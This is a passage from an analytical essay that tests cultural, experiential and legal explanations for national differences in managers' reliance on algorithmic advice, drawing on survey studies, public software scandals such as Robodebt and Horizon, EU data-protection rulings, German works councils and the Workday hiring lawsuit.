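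The OECD survey results do not fit these theories well. Japan has a tight culture and the United States a loose one, yet American firms were more than twice as likely to have algorithmic management software. Japanese managers most often gave cost as their reason for not adopting the tools, and defenders of the cultural view can fairly reply that tightness theory does not cover cost. But then tightness could explain only how closely managers follow the tools they have, which the OECD did not measure.

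### What the public fears in 20 countries

Researchers have tested cultural explanations in far more countries by surveying the general public. For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. They then rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

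Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. To check that these gaps were not due to chance, the researchers built 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. The variance between the artificial countries' averages ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 for the real countries.

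Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI in a job when it seemed to lack the traits the job needed. For each person and job, they counted the traits on which the person thought AI could match or exceed what the job required. Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear. In this model, culture affects fear by shaping what people expect of a good judge or manager and what they think machines can become.

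Dong and colleagues tested whether fear of AI in six jobs correlated with cultural looseness, five of Hofstede's dimensions (including power distance and individualism), national income, religiosity or the rule of law. They found no significant correlation for any job. With 20 countries, a correlation had to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link, but it would have detected a trait that accounted for most of the variation between countries.

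The results also don't divide simply into a wary West and a trusting East. The participants in the original experiments on algorithm aversion were American, so the aversion may be peculiar to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) examined a 2023 poll of 31 countries and found that people in developed Western economies were significantly less positive about AI than people elsewhere. She considers whether non-Western citizens perceive machines differently, and whether people who live with inconsistent or corrupt officials prefer the precision of an algorithm. In the second case, the cause would be weak institutions.

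Indians and Saudis reported as much fear of AI as Americans did. People can be hopeful about AI in general and still fear an AI judge. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could also raise both reported hope and reported fear. Tightness, the strictness of a culture's social norms, only partly fits these results. Japan, China and Turkey are tight cultures that reported little fear, but India is also tight and was among the most fearful.

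None of this measures how much managers trust algorithms. A respondent who fears an AI manager is probably imagining being managed by one, whereas a manager with a pricing tool keeps their job and gets advice from the tool.

### Country averages and individual managers

Even when national differences are large, most of the variation is between people in the same country. In the study of fears, the averages of artificial countries of 500 people had a variance of about 2 by chance alone, which implies a variance of about 1,000 between individuals. The variance between real countries was 13 to 37, so it made up only 1% to 4% of the total.

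Nationality mattered more among the pilots. If the 12 countries' rates of agreement followed a bell curve, their 53-point range would imply a standard deviation of about 16 points. If half of all pilots accepted a statement, nationality would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in their answers. Knowing a pilot's country would help a little in guessing the pilot's attitude, but the guess would often be wrong.

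Averages can also exaggerate how well a theory explains people, because averaging removes the personal differences that dominate any one person's answer. In the study of fears, the number of matched traits explained 40% of the variation between the countries' averages for each job, or about 15% after Dong and colleagues allowed for some jobs being more frightening than others. It explained only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers, so the theory can hardly predict how a particular manager would react.

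Whether people follow AI advice depends partly on their personal traits. Francis Xavier (2025), in *The Human Factor in AI Integration*, ran three studies with 1,456 people in total. One compared professionals in Britain and Mexico, and found that using AI support for the first time raised collectivists' confidence in their own creativity, but did not raise confidence overall. Another recorded whether people revised a decision after seeing AI advice. Mindful, communal people with little confidence in their creativity followed the advice most, while confident and assertive people resisted it. A country's culture score would not show such differences between two managers in the same office.

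### Culture, wealth, industry and law

The study by Cerar and colleagues covers 172 managers from only seven countries, and all the managers from one country share a single tightness score. A graph of tightness against reliance therefore has seven points, and a correlation across so few points must exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual test of significance. Each point is also uncertain because it averages about 25 managers. If half the managers in a country followed the advice, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

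More managers from the same seven countries would make each country's average more precise, but would not show whether tightness or something else causes the differences. Even if 20 other national traits were unrelated to reliance, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one of them correlated with it at the usual 5% threshold. Cerar and colleagues derived their prediction from an existing theory, so they can't fairly be accused of picking tightness after the fact. But a trait that rises and falls with tightness, such as wealth or trust in government, could still explain the differences.

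Managers in culturally tight countries rely more on AI and also respond more to government endorsement of it. The second finding is the best reply to the objection that something other than tightness explains the difference, because a rival explanation would have to account for both. Wealth alone offers no obvious reason for the response to endorsement. Trust in government does, since people who trust their government would give its endorsement more weight, whether or not their society is tight. Measuring each manager's trust in government as well as the country's tightness would help to decide between these two explanations.

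Research on industrial robots shows how easily industry can pass for culture. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining disparities in robot applications among nations and regions*, found more robots per worker in tighter countries, using data on 32 countries and territories from 1993 to 2022. A difference of one standard deviation in tightness went with 0.28 standard deviations more robots after they controlled for national income. They also found more robots in tighter American states and Chinese provinces. Because the robot industry's federation does not publish regional counts, they estimated each region's robots as

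robots in a region = sum over industries of (region's share of the industry's workers × robots in that industry nationally)

The formula assigns the same number of robots per worker to any two states with the same mix of industries, even if managers in one embrace robots and managers in the other refuse them. It divides the economy into seven broad sectors and counts all manufacturing as one. The result for states therefore shows that tighter states have more workers in sectors that use robots. Guan and colleagues point out that their estimates correlate with other researchers' regional data at between 0.81 and 0.88, but accurate regional figures can still reflect where factories are located.

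The comparison between countries uses actual counts, so it does not have this flaw, but it is statistically weaker. The link between tightness and robots has a p-value of 0.03 with income controlled, and 0.06 with unemployment and collectivism also controlled. Guan and colleagues do not list the size of a country's manufacturing sector among their controls, and it could explain much of why Japan and South Korea have so many robots.

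Guan and colleagues also differ from Cerar and colleagues in their explanation, although both predict more automation in tight cultures. Guan and colleagues start from the usual finding that tight cultures discourage innovation. They argue that robotics still has few rules, so people in tight cultures put creativity into it that they cannot use elsewhere. If so, the tight countries' lead should shrink as governments regulate AI, whereas on Cerar and colleagues' account, official rules favouring AI would widen it. Researchers could test the two explanations by following the same countries before and after such rules take effect.

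Tightness does not always make people more favourable to AI. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* reports, from more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments, that tightness makes consumers more anxious about social interaction and so makes them like human-like AI services less. A theory that can predict enthusiasm for robots, deference to AI advice and dislike of chatbots needs a clear rule for which reaction to expect in a new case, because otherwise almost any national difference will seem to confirm it.

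The measurement of tightness is also disputed. The standard scale has six questions about how people in the respondent's country behave. Treviño, Egri and colleagues gave it to business professionals, teachers and students in China, Mexico, the Netherlands, Russia, Spain and the United States, and found that the six questions did not measure a single trait (*A multi-country, multi-sector replication challenge to the validity of the cultural tightness-looseness measure*, 2021). Unless the scale measures a single trait, it cannot meaningfully be tested for scalar equivalence.

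*The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) criticises the concept more broadly, mainly because its scale records what people believe about their compatriots, and these beliefs may be unfounded national stereotypes. Some of the answers do not correlate with how people in the same country describe their own behaviour. The paper also argues that much of the concept belongs under individualism and collectivism, and that a society can be tight in one area of life and loose in another. If so, a national score may be a poor guide to how strictly firms in that country expect managers to follow software.

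Law is harder to separate from culture than wealth or industry is. Gelfand and colleagues include political institutions in their theory of what makes a society tight, so on their account a country's laws are partly a product of its culture. Controlling for law would then remove some of culture's real effect, but leaving it out would credit culture with whatever law does by itself. Studying more countries would not settle this, because culture and law vary together across countries. Studies of managers who move abroad would be more informative, because these managers keep their upbringing but come under new laws. Studies that give the same software to managers in two countries would also help.

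Pierobon (2026) argues in *Cockpit Culture Clash* that aviation training for multinational crews should build a professional culture that overrides national norms. If such training works, managers' reliance on software should also change with practice. Two managers from the same country could then differ widely because one has used a tool for years and the other has just received it.

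## The view that experience with the tools explains the differences

Two managers with the same upbringing can treat software differently because one has used it for years and the other received it last month. If countries differ in the same way, experience could explain national differences that researchers have attributed to culture. People would trust algorithms to the extent that algorithms had served them well. Trust would be higher in countries whose firms adopted the tools early and trained their staff than in countries where the tools were new, and lower where software had failed badly in public.

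Experience can change what people do. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had watched a model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it. Experience could also explain why trust changes within a few years, whereas national culture rarely changes that fast. But the view is vague about what counts as experience. Hearing about AI, taking a course in it, using it every day and losing money because of it may each affect trust differently.

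### An aircraft-identification experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise with experience and then fall. They reasoned that people who know nothing about AI tend to reject it, while people who know a little overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much. Psychologists call this overconfidence among beginners the Dunning-Kruger effect. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a lot to see both its uses and its limits, and to rely on it in moderation.

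A June 2023 paper tested this view on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. It came out seven months after ChatGPT, so participants' experience of AI came mostly from before chatbots were widely used.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random. Horowitz and Kahn had each person's answers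 from before and after the advice, so they could measure its influence directly, which is not possible with Zara's records.

The table gives their estimates of how often people switched answers after seeing advice from the AI, at different levels of background in AI.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity (having heard about AI from friends, family or the news) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
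| Experience (programming, or knowingly using an AI application) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These percentages understate the AI's influence, because people whose first answer already matched the advice had no reason to switch. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the first answer would match the advice in half of all rounds, however skilled the person was. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they followed it in about 38% of disagreements at the lowest familiarity, 58% at the level where switching peaked and 44% at the highest.

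The curve alone does not show which group relied on the AI by the right amount. The advice was right only half the time, so nobody gained on average by following it, but participants had no way of knowing this. The people who did badly in the practice rounds provide better evidence of calibration. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of the switches corrected a mistake, roughly what guessing would produce, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. The latter were better at telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues call a lack of this skill discrimination loss.

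The curve is steepest for familiarity, which measures only whether people had heard about AI. Having used AI made a difference of five to seven points, which is modest support for the idea that trust depends on experience.

The experiment provides less evidence about differences between countries. Its statistical model includes a separate term for each country to account for that country's average, so the curve compares people with others in the same country. Horowitz and Kahn's main results omit the sizes of these terms, so they do not show which populations relied on the AI most or whether familiarity explains the differences.

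Even if experience with the tools did contribute to the differences between countries, its effect would be small. The largest possible gap on the curve is ten points, between a country where everyone had the lowest familiarity and one where everyone was at the peak. If a third of one country's people moved from the lowest level to the peak, its average would rise by about three points. Two countries on opposite sides of the peak could also rely on the AI equally, despite having very different experience.

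### Training, use and trust

The Melbourne and KPMG survey of the public in 47 countries appears to offer much stronger support. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for emerging and advanced economies.

| Share of respondents who | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| are willing to trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
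| use AI at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| have had training or education in AI | 50% | 32% |
| say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |
| have experienced or observed benefits | 82% | 65% |
| have experienced or observed harms | 46% | 40% |

Training can explain only a small part of the 18-point gap in trust. Across the survey, 60% of people with training were willing to trust AI, compared with 37% of people without it. The share of people with training was 18 percentage points higher in emerging economies. Even if training caused the whole 23-point difference, it would account for only about four points of the gap (0.18 × 23).

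Gillespie and colleagues' own model supports this. It estimates that trust rises by 0.11 standard deviations when AI literacy, a combination of knowledge, confidence and training, rises by one standard deviation. The corresponding estimates are 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.62 for confidence in the institutions and safeguards around AI, and experience with the tools does not necessarily produce that confidence.

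Experience looks more important when researchers compare whole countries. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used national averages from the same survey and found that emerging economies scored 0.64 points higher on the seven-point trust scale. After they controlled for AI literacy, income, age, sex, education and how democratic each country was, the gap shrank to 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

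But this model has 12 explanatory variables and only 47 countries, so its estimates are imprecise. The remaining gap could be nearly half a point, about three-quarters of the original. Literacy and income were also added to the model together, so we cannot tell which of them closed the gap. And two of the three literacy measures are mainly self-ratings. A national tendency to agree with survey statements would raise both self-rated skill and stated trust, making experience look like the cause.

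In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. Gillespie and colleagues think people became more aware of what AI can and cannot do. Horowitz (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which early hype makes a technology seem more effective than it is and users become less likely to look for its errors. Horowitz and Kahn add that disappointed users then distrust the technology even though it has improved, and grow overconfident again once it is mature.

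The countries that gained the most experience with AI did not lose the most trust, which counts against the idea that some countries trust AI more because they are at a different stage of this cycle. Employee use of AI rose fastest in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, from 34–37% to 58–66%. Willingness to rely on AI fell furthest in Japan, from 43% to 21%, and Brazil, from 67% to 53%. The 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, so people may have had different tools in mind when they answered the same questions in the later survey.

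None of these findings are specific to managers. Gillespie and colleagues found that managers use and trust AI at work more than other employees do, but this result compares occupations across the whole survey and does not compare managers in different countries.

### The expectation of greater gains in poorer countries

People in poorer countries may trust AI more because they have more to gain from it, according to Nicole Gillespie, who led the survey, in Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Where doctors are scarce, for example, diagnostic software may provide the only specialist advice available. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, add that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remain after controlling for age and education.

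Higher reliance on a tool could be well calibrated where people's own judgement is less accurate. Suppose a credit tool is right in 80% of cases. A loan officer who would be right 65% of the time alone gains 15 percentage points of accuracy by following it, while one who would be right 85% of the time loses five. The first officer should therefore rely on the tool more, even if both have used it for equally long.

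Polling fits this account. Economics Observatory, a British website where economists answer questions about the economy, describes an Ipsos poll in which every country with income per head below about $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Richer countries, except Singapore, were generally more cautious. The site also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. One explanation in the study is that workers in poorer countries see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills.

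Another explanation is that workers in richer countries know more about information technology and are therefore more aware of its dangers. In this explanation experience lowers trust, whereas in the Melbourne and KPMG survey it seems to raise it. Anyone who attributes high trust in India to experience with AI and low trust in the Netherlands to experience with computers needs to say in advance which kind of experience matters.

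Income is also related to trust differently within countries than between them. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of people who reported a high income were willing to trust AI, compared with 32% of those who reported a low one. If having less made people trust AI more, the reverse should be true. High earners were also much more likely to have had training (70% against 18%), which fits the experience view better. Hope of gain may still affect trust at the national level, because people in a growing economy can expect AI to improve hospitals or create businesses whatever their own income.

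In the survey, emerging economies lead by 17 points on benefits that people have experienced or observed, and by 11 points on benefits they expect (90% against 79%). The larger gap in experience slightly favours the experience view but does not settle the matter, because people who expect a tool to help may also notice more often when it does. Comparing people who have never used AI would be more informative. If non-users in poorer countries also trusted it more than non-users in richer ones, their own experience could not be the reason.

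### Denmark and Romania

Denmark has the highest use of generative AI in the European Union and Romania the lowest, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares these figures with the Melbourne and KPMG scores for trust in AI, which were 3.8 for Denmark and 4.1 for Romania on a seven-point scale. If using AI built trust in it, Denmark should have scored much higher than Romania.

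The test is weaker than it looks, because the people who answered the questions about trust were not typical of their countries. In the Melbourne and KPMG sample, 62% of Romanians used AI at least every few months, compared with 57% of Danes, whereas Eurostat ranks Denmark higher for AI use. The Romanians in the sample were also more likely to hold a degree (56%, compared with 45% of the Danes).

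Eurostat's figures by education suggest how much this matters. In Romania, 42.7% of highly educated people aged 25 to 64 had used generative AI, compared with 11.9% of those with a medium level of education. If Romania had the same share of graduates as the sample and everyone else had a medium level of education, about 29% would have used it. The same calculation gives about 50% for Denmark.

Degrees therefore explain only part of the reversal. The rest probably comes from the Melbourne and KPMG survey's online panels and from its question about use, which covered all AI rather than only generative AI. Whatever the cause, the comparison is between the habits of one group of Romanians and the opinions of another. Within the Melbourne and KPMG sample, Romanians both used and trusted AI slightly more, as the experience view predicts.

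Evidence from Denmark counts more strongly against that view. Lucau and colleagues cite surveys in which Danes' private use of generative AI rose from 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025, while an index of their trust in AI stayed at 0.41. They also cite a Danish study that found no connection between people's experience with generative AI and their trust in it, and that people who recognised the tools' limits trusted the tools' reliability less. Since all of these people live in one country, differences in national culture cannot have hidden an effect of experience.

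Attitudes to AI at work fit the experience view better. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 86% of Danes and 55% of Romanians were positive about robots and AI in the workplace. Danes were also more likely to use generative AI for work (27.2%, compared with 5.2% of Romanians). Managers' views may be closer to these answers than to general trust in AI, but a manager who favours workplace technology might still not follow a particular recommendation.

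### When software fails in public

If good experience builds trust, bad experience on a national scale should damage it. Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have each had a scandal in which a public body harmed thousands of people by relying on faulty software or a faulty automated process.

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people on this basis and left them to prove that they did not owe the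 money. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. A risk-scoring model helped choose which claims officials would examine, and it treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of higher risk. The officials who examined a claim did not learn why the model had flagged it. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

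In Britain, the Post Office began installing accounting software called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon showed cash shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls.

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use computer records as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed this rule, courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Sub-postmasters could rarely do so because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the technical records. Under this presumption, courts initially trust every computer equally,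 whereas calibrated trust would depend on how reliably each system had worked.

Experience shaped trust unevenly in the Horizon case. Many sub-postmasters, who manage small businesses, came to distrust Horizon because its figures didn't match their own accounts. Executives at headquarters did not have that experience and kept defending the software for years. An organisation can therefore trust software that many of its most experienced users distrust, if those users have little say.

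No study appears to have measured managers' trust in algorithms before and after any of these scandals. The OECD's survey of managers did not include Australia, the Netherlands or Britain. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in Britain and Australia, but asked about their use of AI and its effects rather than their trust in it.

Figures for the public show no clear effect of scandals. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 42% of people in Britain, 36% in Australia and 33% in the Netherlands were willing to trust AI, compared with an average of 39% in advanced economies. New Zealand, at 34%, differed little from Australia, and Belgium, at 35%, differed little from the Netherlands, although neither had a scandal as prominent as Robodebt or the Dutch one. The lowest figures were in Finland, at 25%, and Japan, at 28%.

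The Netherlands was among the countries where worry about AI rose most between 2022 and 2024. But the Dutch government had resigned over the benefits scandal in 2021, so the 2022 survey may have come too late to show how much worry the scandal caused.

People may also not connect these failures with AI. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 and Horizon was an accounting system, while most people now associate AI with chatbots. Some may have blamed the government or the Post Office rather than the software. The inquiries, compensation schemes and legal reforms that followed may have changed what managers have to do more than what they believe.

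### Whether trust causes use

Trust could also lead people to use AI, rather than result from using it. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between how often employees use AI at work and how much they trust it there, but this does not show whether use or trust comes first.

Employees' stated reasons suggest that few never use AI because they distrust it. Of the 27% who never used it at work, 58% said it was unhelpful, not required or not used in their work, and only 12% said they did not trust it. By this count, distrust keeps about 3% of all employees from using AI. Distrust could still limit how much the others use AI, or which tasks they give it.

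Managers have more choice than most employees about using a tool, since they may decide whether their firm buys it. If sceptical managers decide against buying one, experience will appear to have produced trust that the other managers already had. Yet the American managers in the OECD survey had the most tools and also reported the most problems with them, so having a tool does not always make people more satisfied with it.

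Training may also improve some habits while worsening others. Among employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 53% of those with AI training said they usually or always engaged critically with AI at work, compared with 40% of those without. But 63% of the trained employees admitted to complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of the untrained, and this difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for how often people used AI. Trained employees might be more honest about their lapses, or, like Horowitz and Kahn's middle group, they might know just enough to be overconfident.

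### Shared beliefs among pilots

People who answer a survey may repeat what colleagues say about a tool instead of reporting their own experience. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, surveyed 562 pilots who flew the Boeing 757 and 767 for one American airline. Pilots with more hours on automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation, reported fewer surprises and were less likely to say they felt like button pushers. Total flying hours had no such general link with comfort, so experience with automation in particular seemed to matter.

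The same survey also suggested that pilots' attitudes depend on more than their own experience. The answers closely matched those from a survey Earl Wiener had published ten years earlier, although Wiener's pilots worked for another airline and typically had less than half as many hours on the aircraft.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a later draft by the same research group, offers an explanation based on interviews with pilots at another American airline who were about to train on the Airbus A320. Some had flown automated aircraft and others had not, but the researchers heard the same sorts of concerns from both. The pilots worried about losing their flying skills and about the computer overriding them. The researchers concluded that pilots share a set of beliefs about automation and use them to answer questions about it, whether or not they have flown automated aircraft.

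They then used the interviews to predict the pattern of answers in the earlier survey. They expected answers to split into two camps where pilots' shared beliefs conflicted, and to form a single cluster where the beliefs agreed. They made clear predictions for ten statements and were right on nine. Guessing would do as well about 1% of the time, but the result is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the researchers had already analysed the survey when they made the predictions and judged for themselves whether a slight split counted.

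Both findings could be true. Shared beliefs might determine which statements pilots disagree about, while experience moves individual pilots towards one side or the other. Similarly, managers who have never used a credit-scoring tool could answer a survey by repeating what people in their industry say about such tools. National differences in their answers would then partly reflect how people in each country talk about algorithms, rather than their experience of using them.

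## The view that law and institutions explain the differences

Some officials base their decisions on calculations, while others in the same kind of job rely on their own judgement. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that the difference depends more on how much outsiders trust the officials than on the officials' own belief in numbers. Distrusted officials adopt fixed numerical rules to show that they did not decide out of favouritism. Officials with a secure position don't need this protection and keep their discretion.

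One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. Under the Flood Control Act of 1936, the federal government could take part in a flood project only if the benefits exceeded the costs. The Corps had powerful opponents who could attack its estimates in Congress. Railways disliked river improvements that took away their freight, electricity companies disliked public dams, and rival federal agencies wanted to build on the same rivers. Over the following decades, the Corps and its rivals worked out increasingly detailed rules for what counted as a benefit and how to price it, which left less to engineers' judgement.

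The French state engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, who planned roads, canals and railways, were at least as good at mathematics. They came from an elite school, held secure posts and seldom had to justify a decision to outsiders. They too calculated the costs and benefits of a railway line, but they weighed the result against other considerations in private and did not treat it as binding.

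Porter's argument suggests that an organisation may rely heavily on algorithms because courts, employees or head office distrust its managers, rather than because the managers trust algorithms. A manager might think a tool mediocre and follow it anyway, because a decision that matches the tool is easier to defend.

The example of the two firms shows how this could work. Suppose following a wrong recommendation costs the firm twice as much as rejecting a good one, so c is 2. Always following the tool then costs the firm 400, compared with 320 for Firm B's selective approach. But if a manager who follows the tool escapes half the blame for an error, while one who overrules it takes all the blame, c for the manager is only 1. The manager's total is then 200 for always following the tool and 280 for Firm B's approach. The manager will therefore follow every recommendation, at the firm's expense,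 without trusting the tool any more than before.

Porter's evidence is historical and comes from a few professions, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is. It is also weak evidence about national character. In the OECD survey, French firms adopted algorithmic management more often than firms in any other European country surveyed, so French managers today evidently do not share the habits of the engineering elite Porter described.

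### Why American firms might want a rule to point to

Unusually many people in the United States can challenge a decision. In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan described how Americans make and enforce policy through lawsuits driven by the parties and their lawyers. Other rich countries more often leave the same disputes to officials, expert panels or negotiation between employers and unions. American litigation is expensive and hard to predict, so a firm may have reason to guard even against suits it would probably win.

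*Regulatory Encounters* (2000), by Kagan and Lee Axelrad, compares multinational companies that did the same work in several countries. The companies generally met more detailed rules and harsher penalties in the United States, without clearly better results. Since the same companies were compared across countries, their own habits could not account for the difference.

Porter and Kagan together offer an explanation for the puzzling American answers in the OECD survey. A firm that expects lawsuits would value software that rates all workers by the same criteria and keeps a record, and its managers would tend to say the software reduces bias. They would also think hard about who is responsible when the software is wrong, which could explain why they report so many problems.

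But fear of lawsuits could equally make a firm avoid software. The effect depends on what a particular law makes risky.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

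Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions simply by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score and SCHUFA would have had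 no duty to explain it.

The ruling gives legal weight to how often loan officers overrule a score. Firm A's managers accepted 94% of the tool's recommendations and Firm B's accepted 60%. A court would more readily conclude that Firm A draws strongly on the tool, although a careful officer who examined every file could also agree 94% of the time. A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to encourage and document overrides. Its officers would then rely less on the score even if they trusted it just as much, and if they overruled good scores only to show that they could, the lender's decisions would get worse.

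In February 2025 the same court ruled on a mobile phone operator's refusal to give an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A manager in the EU who delegates such decisions needs a tool that someone can explain, even if a less transparent one is more accurate.

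The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described the change as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left the change out. The states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged.

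### German works councils

Employees in a German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. German labour courts have long applied the requirement for agreement to any device that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends, so it covers much ordinary office software.

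A German manager who wants a tool that rates call-centre staff must first persuade the works council. The two sides usually sign a written agreement on which data the software may collect, who may see it and whether the employer may use it to discipline anyone. The manager may get the tool with its most intrusive functions switched off. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense.

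The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court held that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, because the employer had no access to the data and so could not use it to monitor them. Most eligible workplaces, especially small ones, have no council.

European federations of employers and unions also reached a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020. According to Riso and colleagues, the federations accepted that humans should stay in control when AI allocates tasks or makes decisions, and set safeguards against intrusive surveillance. Managers may come to accept these norms even if they never face a court case.

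### American discrimination suits

American employers can be liable for a selection method that looks neutral but rejects one group much more often than another, unless they can show that it relates to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. If software passes 60% of male applicants and 42% of female ones, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.7. Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence of disparate impact.

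Software protects a manager against accusations of personal prejudice, but it can make it easier for a large group to sue the company. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the retailer Walmart as a group over pay and promotion. Walmart had left those decisions to local managers, and the court found no common policy that linked the women's claims. If a single piece of software had made the decisions, a common policy would have been much easier to find.

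Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells personnel software, concerns the same issue. Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), a federal court let his age claim go forward on behalf of applicants nationwide in May 2025 because he had adequately alleged a unified policy. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined.

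On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse further classes that could include millions of applicants. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. If the court accepts this, American employers will have less reason to fear being drawn into joint lawsuits because they use the same software. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives March 2027 as the hearing date for the classes.

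Two other rulings in the case affect who bears the risk. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). In March 2026 the judge held that job applicants, and not only employees, can sue over a disparate impact on older people (HR Dive, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its products focus on human decision-making.

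American lenders now face less legal risk from a scoring tool that disadvantages one group than they did a year ago, while American employers may face more. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Mondaq (2026) warns lenders not to abandon their checks, because this liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

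### Model validation in American banks

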